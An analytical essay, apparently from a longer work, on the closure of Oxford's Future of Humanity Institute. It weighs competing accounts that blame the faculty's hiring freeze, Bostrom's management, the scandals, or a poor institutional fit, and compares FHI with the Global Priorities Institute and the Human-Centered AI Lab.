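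Sandberg's personal essay, *Thoughts at the End of an Era*, gives a better idea of how such mistakes could happen. He describes an earnest culture at FHI, in which people did not pretend to be interested in things that bored them and were sometimes "mystified" that others did not share their views. That earnestness is useful when arguing about research, but it makes it harder to get on with a faculty, where people are expected to show some polite interest in each other's concerns.

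The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, a friend of Sandberg's who had visited FHI twice, made a similar guess on his blog three days after the closure. He wrote that to "an FHI kind of person", reducing the risk of catastrophe by even one part in a million seems obviously urgent, and having to justify such work by the usual academic standards seems "almost perverse". Such a person starts to ignore some of academia's rituals, and relations with the rest of the university eventually collapse. Häggström had no inside knowledge and said he was mostly drawing on his own mind and experience. But his guess fits the complaints about Gmail and missing risk assessments, and it doesn't assume that anyone acted in bad faith. He also thought that Sandberg's three short paragraphs on FHI's failings were "hardly the full story".

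A small group can run itself informally, but a larger one needs more structure. In his last admission, Sandberg writes that "in my opinion we somewhat failed" to make this change without too much bureaucracy or too little delegation. As money came in, FHI let people set up their own subgroups with wide autonomy, and it still held very few planning meetings.

Sandberg often found out what his colleagues were working on from the main whiteboard. In the essay he recommends whiteboards as a "quiet" way to keep everyone informed without interrupting them with meetings and emails. This works well for sharing ideas if everyone walks past the same board, but contracts, visas and phone bills need someone to be responsible for them. The pandemic then emptied the office, and the staff missed the old whiteboards when they moved to Trajan House. The freeze was partly to blame for leaving a researcher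 without a line manager from mid-2022, but an institute of any size should have been able to decide who supervised whom.

### The fish and the reef

In *Thoughts at the End of an Era*, Sandberg also writes that FHI closed because it "did not fit in with the surrounding administrative culture". He extends his comparison of Oxford to a coral reef, where a fish that has outgrown its hole can stay as it is, exposed to predators, or enlarge the hole and upset its neighbours. He concludes that a growing organisation has to change how it works internally and build up its relationships with whatever surrounds it.

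The two halves of the report are more closely connected than it makes clear. Oxford's structure was hard to change, and FHI kept growing without making the allies that a larger institute needed. It also lost some, starting with James Martin. The Uehiro Centre, which the report calls a "natural ally", had been close to FHI from the early days in Littlegate House until FHI moved out in 2021.

But the comparison makes the closure seem more like a natural event than it was. The faculty decided to impose the freeze and to stop renewing contracts, and FHI chose to accept £13.3 million and start several programmes at once. The comparison also leaves no room for negotiation, though FHI had once negotiated quite successfully with the faculty's head of administration. Sandberg also doesn't say who the predators were.

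### The hiring rules

In his section on what FHI did well, Sandberg praises its mix of people and disciplines but qualifies the praise with complaints about hiring. Besides the trouble with senior people from other faculties, he says that requiring a conventional career, such as a postdoctoral post at an elite university, worked against minorities. He advises anyone imitating FHI to avoid such requirements.

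Both problems may have had the same cause. A panel that includes philosophers can't easily judge an engineer's or a biologist's work, so it is likely to rely on credentials. People whom elite universities have tended to overlook are less likely to have them.

Despite these obstacles, Drexler, an engineer, joined in 2011, and the political scientist Allan Dafoe came in 2017 to start the AI governance programme. Sandberg doesn't explain how FHI managed these appointments, though an explanation would have been useful to anyone trying to do the same.

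### Advice to imitators

The report gives advice for anyone who wants to start another FHI. The most disputed part is its praise for short contracts as a way to try people out and keep careerists away. Sandberg's rough estimate of a 30% extension rate probably makes FHI look more ruthless than it was, since the Research Scholars Programme was meant to last two years and many of its scholars would have moved on anyway.

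On the EA Forum, a commenter replied that such contracts also put off mid-career academics, especially those with families, who might have a lot to offer but would never give up a permanent job for a temporary one. This is a strong objection, because people can turn down a short contract without being careerists. It also applies to Sandberg's complaint about senior appointments. Even if the faculty had approved every candidate, many established professors would have turned down a two-year post. FHI's own policy made it harder to recruit people who might have had some standing with the faculty.

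Another commenter worried about the effect on people's mental health and drew a different lesson from the difficulty of dismissing university staff. They suggested that a new institute could set up outside a university and offer its researchers reasonable job security.

Short contracts are common in British research. Wonkhe's *Research flexibility doesn't have to mean researcher precarity* cites a trade union's figure that nearly two thirds of research staff are on fixed terms. Unusually, Sandberg thinks short contracts made FHI's research bolder. A survey of geographers suggests the opposite. In Science|Business' *Survey of UK researchers finds that precarious employment leads to conservative science*, one respondent felt pressed to work on "topical" issues and lost weeks of thinking time to applications. The survey covered 364 academics, and 83% of those on fixed-term contracts had considered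 leaving, according to Times Higher Education's *Use of fixed-term posts ‘stifling more critical research’*.

Many of FHI's researchers could move to AI companies or to nonprofits that liked unconventional work, so they had less reason to play safe than, say, geographers who need their next job from another geography department. The contracts therefore probably did less harm at FHI than they would in most departments, at least while it could renew them. In his essay, Sandberg concedes that they were "not great career-wise" and "really bit us once we could not hire". He left that warning out of the report's advice, though anyone imitating FHI would need it.

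He also advises valuing long-term funding with few restrictions on topic over large sums. FHI's early years support this advice, but the unspent 2018 grant suggests that an institute inside a university also needs the university's agreement to spend the money, preferably before the money arrives.

Sandberg recommends curious operations staff who understand the mission, and says that most of the really successful ones joined in FHI's discussions and helped write papers. Taking part probably explains why they worked so hard for FHI, but it didn't necessarily mean they knew whom to talk to in the faculty. Sandberg separately advises finding "friendly local translators and bridgebuilders".

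Sandberg's advice on politics is the hardest to follow. He lists "organizational politics" among the things FHI deliberately gave little weight to, and he counts this as part of what made it special. He tells imitators to shield eccentric researchers from the university as much as possible, but adds in brackets that they should not ignore institutional politics. If the researchers don't deal with the university, somebody else has to, and he doesn't say who or how much power they would need.

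In a comment that Sandberg includes, an unnamed member of FHI doubts that any template would work. The member attributes the institute's success to rare people and an intellectual culture, and warns that an administrator who copied its structure would be running a cargo cult. That may be right about how FHI got its ideas, but FHI still had good people and much of its culture when the faculty stopped it from hiring, so they were not enough to keep it going.

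### What Sandberg left out

Sandberg does not mention the 1996 email, Bostrom's apology, the investigation or the suspension anywhere in the report's 92 pages. He describes Cotton-Barratt as the leader of the Research Scholars Programme but does not mention his resignation or his letter. He also leaves out the approach to the vice-chancellor and the attempts to find FHI a new home.

These omissions make the faculty look more responsible for the decline. Sandberg writes that the institute lost lead researchers and many junior ones because of the freeze. That is true but incomplete, because when Cotton-Barratt left he criticised Bostrom's management, and Sandbrink complained of Bostrom's behaviour. Sandberg presents every failure as something "we" did, and never discusses Bostrom's share of the responsibility as director.

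He had understandable reasons to be discreet. He was writing a farewell to an institute he loved, the suspension was a personnel matter, and Bostrom was an old friend. He also had a personal interest, since he had publicised the apology and defended Bostrom. He didn't need to retell the whole affair, but he left out the director's suspension, which was one of the main events of the institute's final years.

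The list of failures doesn't include the quality of FHI's research either. In his essay, Sandberg concedes that FHI's members may have shared a view of the world and the future that needed "more constant challenge". Carla Cremer, a former research scholar, was much harsher. She told Ough that a good part of the research was poor and perhaps even harmful, because FHI treated AI, pandemics and other dangers as separate problems when it should have studied the institutions and incentives that make all of them worse. According to Ough, FHI usually replied that such work was valid but unlikely to produce quick results, especially at a small institute. There is no sign that objections like Cremer's influenced the faculty.

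In an appendix on FHI's changing mission statements, Sandberg says of the institute's website that "we lost the ability to update the site in 2022", about two years before FHI closed. He doesn't say whether Oxford had withdrawn access or the person who ran the site had left.

Sandberg doesn't give the faculty's reasons for the freeze or for ending the contracts. He comes closest in a bracketed remark about the faculty's limited capacity for hiring, and near the end he writes only that "circumstances made it impossible to continue". He also doesn't mention the lack of operational bandwidth that Bostrom says the university cited, though Sandberg may not have known of it when he finished the report.

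## Who was at fault: the competing accounts tested

Oxford never explained the freeze, so other people have had to work out the causes. Newspapers reported the closure together with the scandals around Bostrom and effective altruism. FHI's staff blame the faculty, while Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks Bostrom did most of the damage. Ough, who interviewed many of the people involved, concludes that the institute and the faculty were a poor fit. More than one of these explanations can be true, but they differ on when the trouble should have started and which other institutes should have had it too.

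### The scandals

Cherwell's article on the closure also covered the 1996 email, the backlash that followed and Elon Musk's £1 million donation in 2015. Ough complains that The Guardian called Bostrom an "Elon Musk-backed philosopher" because of a single donation, and then recounted effective altruism's scandals again. Readers could easily have concluded that Oxford closed FHI because it had become an embarrassment.

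There is a reasonable case for this. The faculty had put up with a frozen FHI for more than two years before the email became news, then gave up on the institute within a year. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried in November 2023, around when the faculty decided not to renew the contracts. Oxford would also have had a good reason to keep quiet about such a motive, because its investigators had accepted Bostrom's apology as sincere, and closing his institute over the email would have looked like punishing him anyway. The university's assurance to Bostrom that the email played no part therefore doesn't settle the matter.

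The dates are a much bigger problem for this explanation. The freeze began in late 2020, about two years before FTX collapsed and more than two years before the email became news. By January 2023 FHI had already been shrinking for two years. Even a hostile critic accepts this. Demarty (2024), in *Death in academia*, a column for the Marxist newspaper Weekly Worker, dismisses the research of Bostrom's circle as worthless and makes the most of the email. But Demarty concedes that the institute was in trouble long before the scandals. (He also lists Bankman-Fried among FHI's generous donors, though Ough mentions no such gift.)

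The scandals could still have contributed to FHI's closure. The commenter in *FHI has shut down yesterday* who had been consulted about FHI's position couldn't imagine that the controversy "helped in winning allies in Oxford". FHI badly needed allies in 2023, when it was looking for a new host and its director was suspended for part of the year.

But the faculty might have ended the contracts in 2023 even without a scandal. Each year of the freeze made FHI smaller, so closing it put fewer people out of work and stopped less research. An institute with 40 staff and a new £13.3 million grant would have been hard to close, but by late 2023 the faculty had only a handful of contracts left to end.

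FTX is a weaker explanation than the email. William MacAskill, who founded effective altruism with Ord, had advised Bankman-Fried's charitable fund and worked at the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) in the same faculty. If Oxford had wanted to punish people for their links to Bankman-Fried, GPI should have been in at least as much trouble as FHI, but GPI stayed open until 2025.

Some people think Oxford disliked FHI's research, apart from any concern about the scandals. One commenter in *FHI has shut down yesterday* sympathised with the university because they thought FHI's later work had blurred the line between science and activism. Their example was a proposal for a national institute for biological security, which they agreed with but did not think belonged in a university. Another commenter replied that social scientists publish policy recommendations all the time, many far more controversial.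 The reply is convincing, especially since Oxford had boasted of FHI's influence on policy in its REF submission. As for the attacks on longtermism, Torres was a longtermist until about 2019, and the Truthdig articles came out in 2023. Some Oxford philosophers may well have disliked longtermism earlier, but none seems to have said so under their own name.

### The faculty

Bostrom called the closure "death by bureaucracy", and Singh told Ough that it was "death by a thousand paper cuts". The case against the faculty is strong even if nobody there wanted to harm FHI. The faculty knew that most of FHI's staff had short contracts, so it must have known that a long ban on hiring would empty the institute. It kept the ban for more than three years, restricted fundraising even though FHI ran largely on outside money, and then ended the remaining contracts without a public explanation. The punishment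 seems out of proportion to whatever FHI had done wrong with its paperwork.

This accusation has two versions that don't fit together well. In one, Oxford's slow and rigid bureaucracy would have worn down any ambitious institute. Bostrom seems closer to this version. He called the situation with the faculty "intolerable", but Ough found him gentle about the people who worked there. In the other version, which Ough heard from the staff, the faculty designed the freeze to throttle their work. Under the first version, the faculty would not have needed a special measure against FHI. If it imposed one, the rules alone can't explain what happened, and the question is why it singled out this institute.

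Ó hÉigeartaigh has a good reply to the account that blames Oxford's bureaucracy. He believes the administration behaved very badly at times, but thinks it was roughly as bad as one should expect from a thousand-year-old institution with more than 10,000 employees. Bostrom knew what Oxford was like, chose to work there and benefited from its reputation, especially in the early years. In Ó hÉigeartaigh's view, he should then have learned to operate within its limits or moved FHI elsewhere.

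This reply is less convincing about the hiring freeze. Universities are often slow to approve posts, but they rarely impose a three-year hiring freeze on an institute with millions in the bank. Bostrom could hardly have expected that when he founded FHI, though he could have expected the 308 emails.

Whether the freeze was fair depends heavily on what the faculty asked of FHI in return for lifting it. If the faculty set reasonable conditions and Bostrom ignored them, he is largely to blame for how long the freeze lasted. If it set no conditions, or ones he couldn't meet without new staff, the freeze amounted to a slow closure. The evidence is mixed. The faculty allowed some exceptions to the freeze and reviewed FHI in 2022, which suggests that it hadn't yet given up on the institute. But no former staff member has publicly described any conditions.

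A milder remedy was probably available. If the faculty's office lacked the capacity to handle FHI's hiring and grants, FHI might have solved the problem by paying for more staff there. Two extra administrators would have cost perhaps £100,000 a year, less than 1% of the 2018 grant. Open Philanthropy and the faculty would both have had to agree. The faculty may have refused an offer, or FHI may never have made one, since it tended to see the office as an opponent.

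The staff's belief that the faculty meant to force FHI to close remains unproven. The faculty certainly meant to stop FHI from growing, because a hiring freeze has no other purpose. It may have intended only that, and then found after two or three years that little was left to save.

### Bostrom

Soon after the closure, someone on the EA Forum asked why Oxford had been so uncooperative. Another user suggested jealousy, fear for Oxford's reputation, a parasitic bureaucracy that wanted FHI's money, or "garden variety incompetence". Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had dealt with the faculty for four years, responded that he expected Bostrom's incompetence at managing the relationship was the biggest single cause of what happened.

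He later said that he would normally have put it less bluntly, but he stood by the claim. He was frustrated that people considered only explanations in which Oxford was at fault, some of which insulted administrators he had worked with. He also wrote that many people who had worked at FHI thought it severely mismanaged for a long time.

Ó hÉigeartaigh praises Bostrom for protecting the freedom FHI needed to choose its questions, even though this sometimes seriously strained relations with the faculty. He admits he might not have had the courage to do the same, and he doesn't think Bostrom should have run a more conventional institute. But he advises anyone who means to be weird in one way to try to be easy to deal with in others, and he thinks many of FHI's fights were over procedures it could have followed without harming its research.

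Carla Cremer, the former research scholar who criticised the quality of FHI's work, is harsher about Bostrom himself. She told Ough that his autocratic leadership overrode signs that something was wrong at FHI, much as a brain can ignore the body's signals of stress. She thinks stubbornness is good in a philosopher but bad in the head of an institute that has to navigate a "deeply political" landscape.

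The word "autocratic" doesn't fit everything else that people report about Bostrom. Sandberg describes researchers who set up their own groups with wide autonomy, and the researcher who joined in 2021 hardly heard from Bostrom. These accounts and the charge of autocracy could both be accurate if Bostrom left the research alone but insisted on having his way over administration and dealings with Oxford. That would have been unfortunate, because he most needed other people's judgement on administration. Cremer is right that there were warnings. In 2019 Bostrom's own staff listed a hiring freeze among the things that might destroy FHI, and Cotton-Barratt raised similar concerns in his resignation letter two years later.

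Habryka argued on the forum that Bostrom's stubbornness had done more good than harm. He saw FHI's 19 years as mainly a success, because he couldn't think of another institute in a similar position that had kept its independence and integrity for so long. He had repeatedly seen Oxford bully FHI, in a way that seemed crazy to him, and he thought FHI should have fought back, for example by threatening to leave before the university smothered it. Institutions that give in to such pressure, he thought, tend to end up with "vapid ideas". He compared FHI with two Cambridge centres where Ó hÉigeartaigh had held senior roles, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, and thought both had done more harm than good.

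The objection is important because an institute can survive by giving up whatever made it worth having. But the Cambridge centres are poor evidence for it. Habryka gave no examples of what they had done wrong, though he had criticised one of them in print some years earlier. Ó hÉigeartaigh replied that he had never had Bostrom's freedom there. He was far from being a professor when he arrived, and he answered to a board of senior academics, most of whom did not work on existential risk and saw things differently from him. So if the centres did go wrong, his politeness to administrators may not have been the cause.

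Habryka's argument also covers only some of the fights. Bostrom could have followed Oxford's rules on travel and email without changing what he wrote in *Superintelligence*. A threat to leave might have worked in 2018 or 2019, when FHI had money and a large staff, but only if Bostrom had been ready to carry it out. His senior colleagues valued their connection with Oxford and were reluctant to go, and the faculty's officers could probably tell. FHI did try to pressure the university through Open Philanthropy, but this only annoyed people.

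Habryka softened his view after reading Ó hÉigeartaigh's longer reply and talking privately with other people from FHI. He still thought the university had done some unreasonable things, but he had more sympathy with the worry that people were rewriting history to make Oxford the villain. He also accepted that FHI's lack of empathy and practicality had hurt both the institute and the university. This concession deserves more weight than most opinions on the forum because he had started as one of Bostrom's firmest defenders and shifted after checking with people who had been there.

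Another former colleague, apparently Carrick Flynn (both Ó hÉigeartaigh and Habryka call him Carrick), joined the discussion. He had spent three and a half years at FHI and had also had to manage relations with the faculty. He compared the job to standing between a belt grinder and a bigger belt grinder, which suggests that he felt pressure from both FHI and Oxford, presumably more from Oxford. He writes of "hostile social dynamics" and divides the blame differently from Ó hÉigeartaigh, but doesn't say how. He also urged Habryka to give Ó hÉigeartaigh's view weight, even against his own experience.

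The people who did this work therefore agree that it was very hard, and neither of them blames only one side. Their accounts are some of the best evidence available, because FHI's researchers had much less contact with the faculty. But they aren't a random sample of opinion. Ó hÉigeartaigh found the exchange with Habryka stressful and said he would be more hesitant to criticise people and institutions that the forum admires. Other former staff who blame Bostrom may have decided not to post, since many of them still work in a field where he is widely respected, and blaming Oxford's bureaucracy carries little risk for them.

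The timing also weakens the case against Bostrom. He was director for FHI's whole existence and was already fighting the faculty over small things in 2011. If his management had been enough to cause a freeze, the faculty might have imposed one years earlier. Ó hÉigeartaigh explains the delay by saying that the bad feeling compounded over time, but he left about five years before the freeze and could only predict how the later years would go. His explanation is plausible, but other things also changed between 2015 and 2020. FHI grew several times larger, and it no longer had Ó hÉigeartaigh. Bostrom's habits probably did much more damage in an institute of 40 people than in one of ten, especially when nobody had managed to compensate for them for long.

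### A bad match

Ough thinks the basic problem was that FHI and the faculty valued different things. He calls FHI a victim of bureaucracy, but says FHI had also sinned against the bureaucracy. On this view, neither side has to be a villain, since each judged its own work by reasonable standards.

Users of the EA Forum argued over whether Oxford or FHI gained more from their association. One thought that FHI's work would outlast most academic philosophy, and that FHI would have brought Oxford more prestige than it received. Another replied that, to a philosophy faculty, FHI's list of important papers looked rather short for an institute that had run for nearly two decades. Others pointed out that influence differs from prestige, since respectable people may avoid mentioning someone who is very influential. A more conciliatory user suggested that FHI had benefited from Oxford's prestige early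 on and would later give back more than it had received.

If the last suggestion is right, hosting FHI benefited Oxford overall but not the faculty. The benefits would come over decades and go mostly to the university, while the faculty had to process the grants and contracts right away. A faculty board considering only its own interests could easily have decided that FHI wasn't worth the work.

Demarty reaches a similar conclusion from a much less friendly position. He describes Oxford philosophy as "fusty" and committed to highly technical analytic work, and suspects that FHI's odd mixture of disciplines didn't fit. In his view, FHI treated thought experiments, which philosophers use to test principles, as real events in the distant future, and this would have offended philosophers' standards of rigour. This is guesswork by an outsider, and Demarty admits that he isn't sure what frightened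 the dons. His view of FHI's methods is also a caricature, because much of its work on AI and pandemics dealt with near-term dangers, though some philosophers in the faculty may well have shared that view.

This explanation is incomplete because the bad match lasted for 15 years before the freeze. FHI was odd from the start, yet a monthly meeting was once enough to get the two sides to cooperate. The match got worse as FHI grew, but a poor match only makes conflict likely, and people still have to decide how to respond to it.

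FHI could have hired someone with real authority to deal with the faculty, or left while it was strong, as Bostrom now wishes he had. The faculty could have helped it move to another part of Oxford. The AI governance team did leave, which is the clearest case of either side solving the problem. Blaming the mismatch between the two organisations is kinder than blaming the faculty or Bostrom, but it doesn't explain why they stayed together until FHI had almost no staff left. One reason is that FHI's staff wanted to keep the Oxford name, and another may be that the faculty wanted to keep FHI's money and its credit in the REF.

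### The Global Priorities Institute

GPI is the best test of these explanations because it resembled FHI in many of the ways that might have annoyed Oxford. Its researchers studied how to do the most good and wrote a great deal about longtermism and existential risk. It also shared FHI's faculty, building and ties to effective altruism, as well as some of its funders.

During the freeze that stopped FHI from recruiting, the faculty advertised a four-year post at the Global Priorities Institute, *Senior Research Fellow in Philosophy* (2021). The post was based at Trajan House and paid between £42,149 and £50,296. So the faculty was willing to hire people to work on big questions about the future, in a building full of effective altruists. This is hard to reconcile with a dislike of longtermism, and it counts against the idea that Oxford's rules would have destroyed any institute of this kind.

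Contract length may be important. FHI advertised its research scholar posts for two years. An institute with 20 researchers on two-year contracts has to renew or replace ten of them a year, but with four-year contracts, only five. GPI's longer contract was for a more senior post, so the two aren't quite comparable, and a single advert doesn't establish GPI's general policy. But GPI probably made less work per researcher for the faculty's office than FHI did.

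Oxford also accepted money for GPI from FHI's main funder. Sometime after February 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended two grants worth £2,395,000 for GPI's running costs, partly through the university and partly through Effective Ventures Foundation, the charity that had handled a grant for FHI's running costs in 2021. GPI had evidently bypassed the university for part of its funding, as FHI had, without losing the faculty's support. That makes it less likely that the faculty froze FHI because it disliked FHI's donor or its use of an outside charity.

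The Global Priorities Institute's (GPI's) work was easier for academics to recognise than FHI's. Its closing page lists articles in leading philosophy journals such as *Ethics*, *Noûs* and *The Journal of Philosophy*, and work by its affiliates in top economics journals. It ran 20 academic workshops and a lecture series named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. Young economists from its training programme went on to places like Stanford, Chicago and MIT. In *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, Eva Vivalt credits her predecessor, the philosopher Hilary Greaves, with building a community of academics in philosophy and economics. GPI wanted to persuade other academics to take up its questions, so it had to write in a way they respected, whereas FHI increasingly wrote for governments, AI researchers and the public.

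The comparison therefore supports the explanations based on mismatch and on management, but it can't distinguish between them, because GPI had both different directors and a different style of research. GPI also started 13 years later, so it had no old quarrels with the faculty and could learn from FHI's mistakes. FHI would have had to give up a good deal to become like GPI. An institute that wrote mainly for philosophy and economics journals might never have produced *Superintelligence* or a large AI governance team.

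GPI has since closed too, at the end of July 2025. Ough's book, published that summer, still describes it as having survived the faculty's bureaucracy. GPI's closing page doesn't explain why it closed, and nobody else seems to have given a definite reason in public.

Vivalt had announced before then that she was leaving for personal reasons, and the philosopher Adam Bales took over as acting director. Vivalt wrote that funding had become less plentiful, but denied that this was the main reason for running GPI's student fellowship less often. She said the fellowship took up too much of the researchers' time. She also described a plan to do less research within GPI and to support a network of academics at other universities, and saw it as a sign of maturity that most work in the field now happened elsewhere. An institute with that plan might reasonably decide that it no longer needed to exist,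 but GPI might also have run short of money or lost the faculty's support.

Two institutes with similar interests closed in the same faculty within 16 months. That is weak evidence that the faculty was to blame for FHI's closure while the reason for GPI's is unknown. The faculty let GPI hire during the years when it stopped FHI from hiring, and any account of the freeze has to explain that difference. Unlike FHI's closing notice, GPI's closing page contains no complaint about the faculty, though GPI's staff may just have been more diplomatic. GPI's closure does weaken the case that FHI would be safe at Oxford today if it had behaved more like GPI.

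### The Human-Centered AI Lab

Ough suspects that Oxford meant the Human-Centered AI Lab to replace FHI. He writes that Oxford announced the lab within four months of FHI's closure, but the Daily Nous report *New “Human-Centered AI Lab” at Oxford* (2024) is dated 6 September, nearly five months after the closure. The lab was to bring philosophers and technologists together to turn philosophical ideas into open-source software. In *Launch of new Human-Centered AI Lab*, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy presented it jointly with the university's Institute for Ethics in AI and compared its planned route from philosophy to code with the old one from philosophy to law.

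This counts against the view that the faculty closed FHI because it disliked unusual research or rich donors from the technology industry. The lab writes software, which is not traditional philosophy. Its money came from the Cosmos Institute, founded by the AI entrepreneur Brendan McCord. In a University of Oxford announcement, McCord said the institute had provided founding support for the lab and endowed a professorship of philosophy and AI, which carries his name.

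The arrangement differed from FHI's in ways the faculty would have liked. The lab's director, Philipp Koralus, had been on the faculty for about a decade, according to the HAI Lab, and has a joint doctorate in philosophy and neuroscience. He presumably already knew how to get things done there. An endowed chair is also permanent, while a large grant for short-term posts requires a lot of hiring and leaves the university with little once the money runs out.

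The lab is much weaker evidence of a plan to replace FHI. Endowing a professorship usually takes many months of negotiation, so Oxford was probably already talking to McCord when the faculty decided to end FHI's contracts. But a large faculty can close one centre and open another for unrelated reasons, particularly in 2024, when many universities were setting up AI programmes. FHI also had few staff left by then and could hardly hire, so the faculty didn't need to close it to make room for Koralus. There is no sign that McCord asked Oxford to close FHI, or that anyone at Oxford offered to do so.
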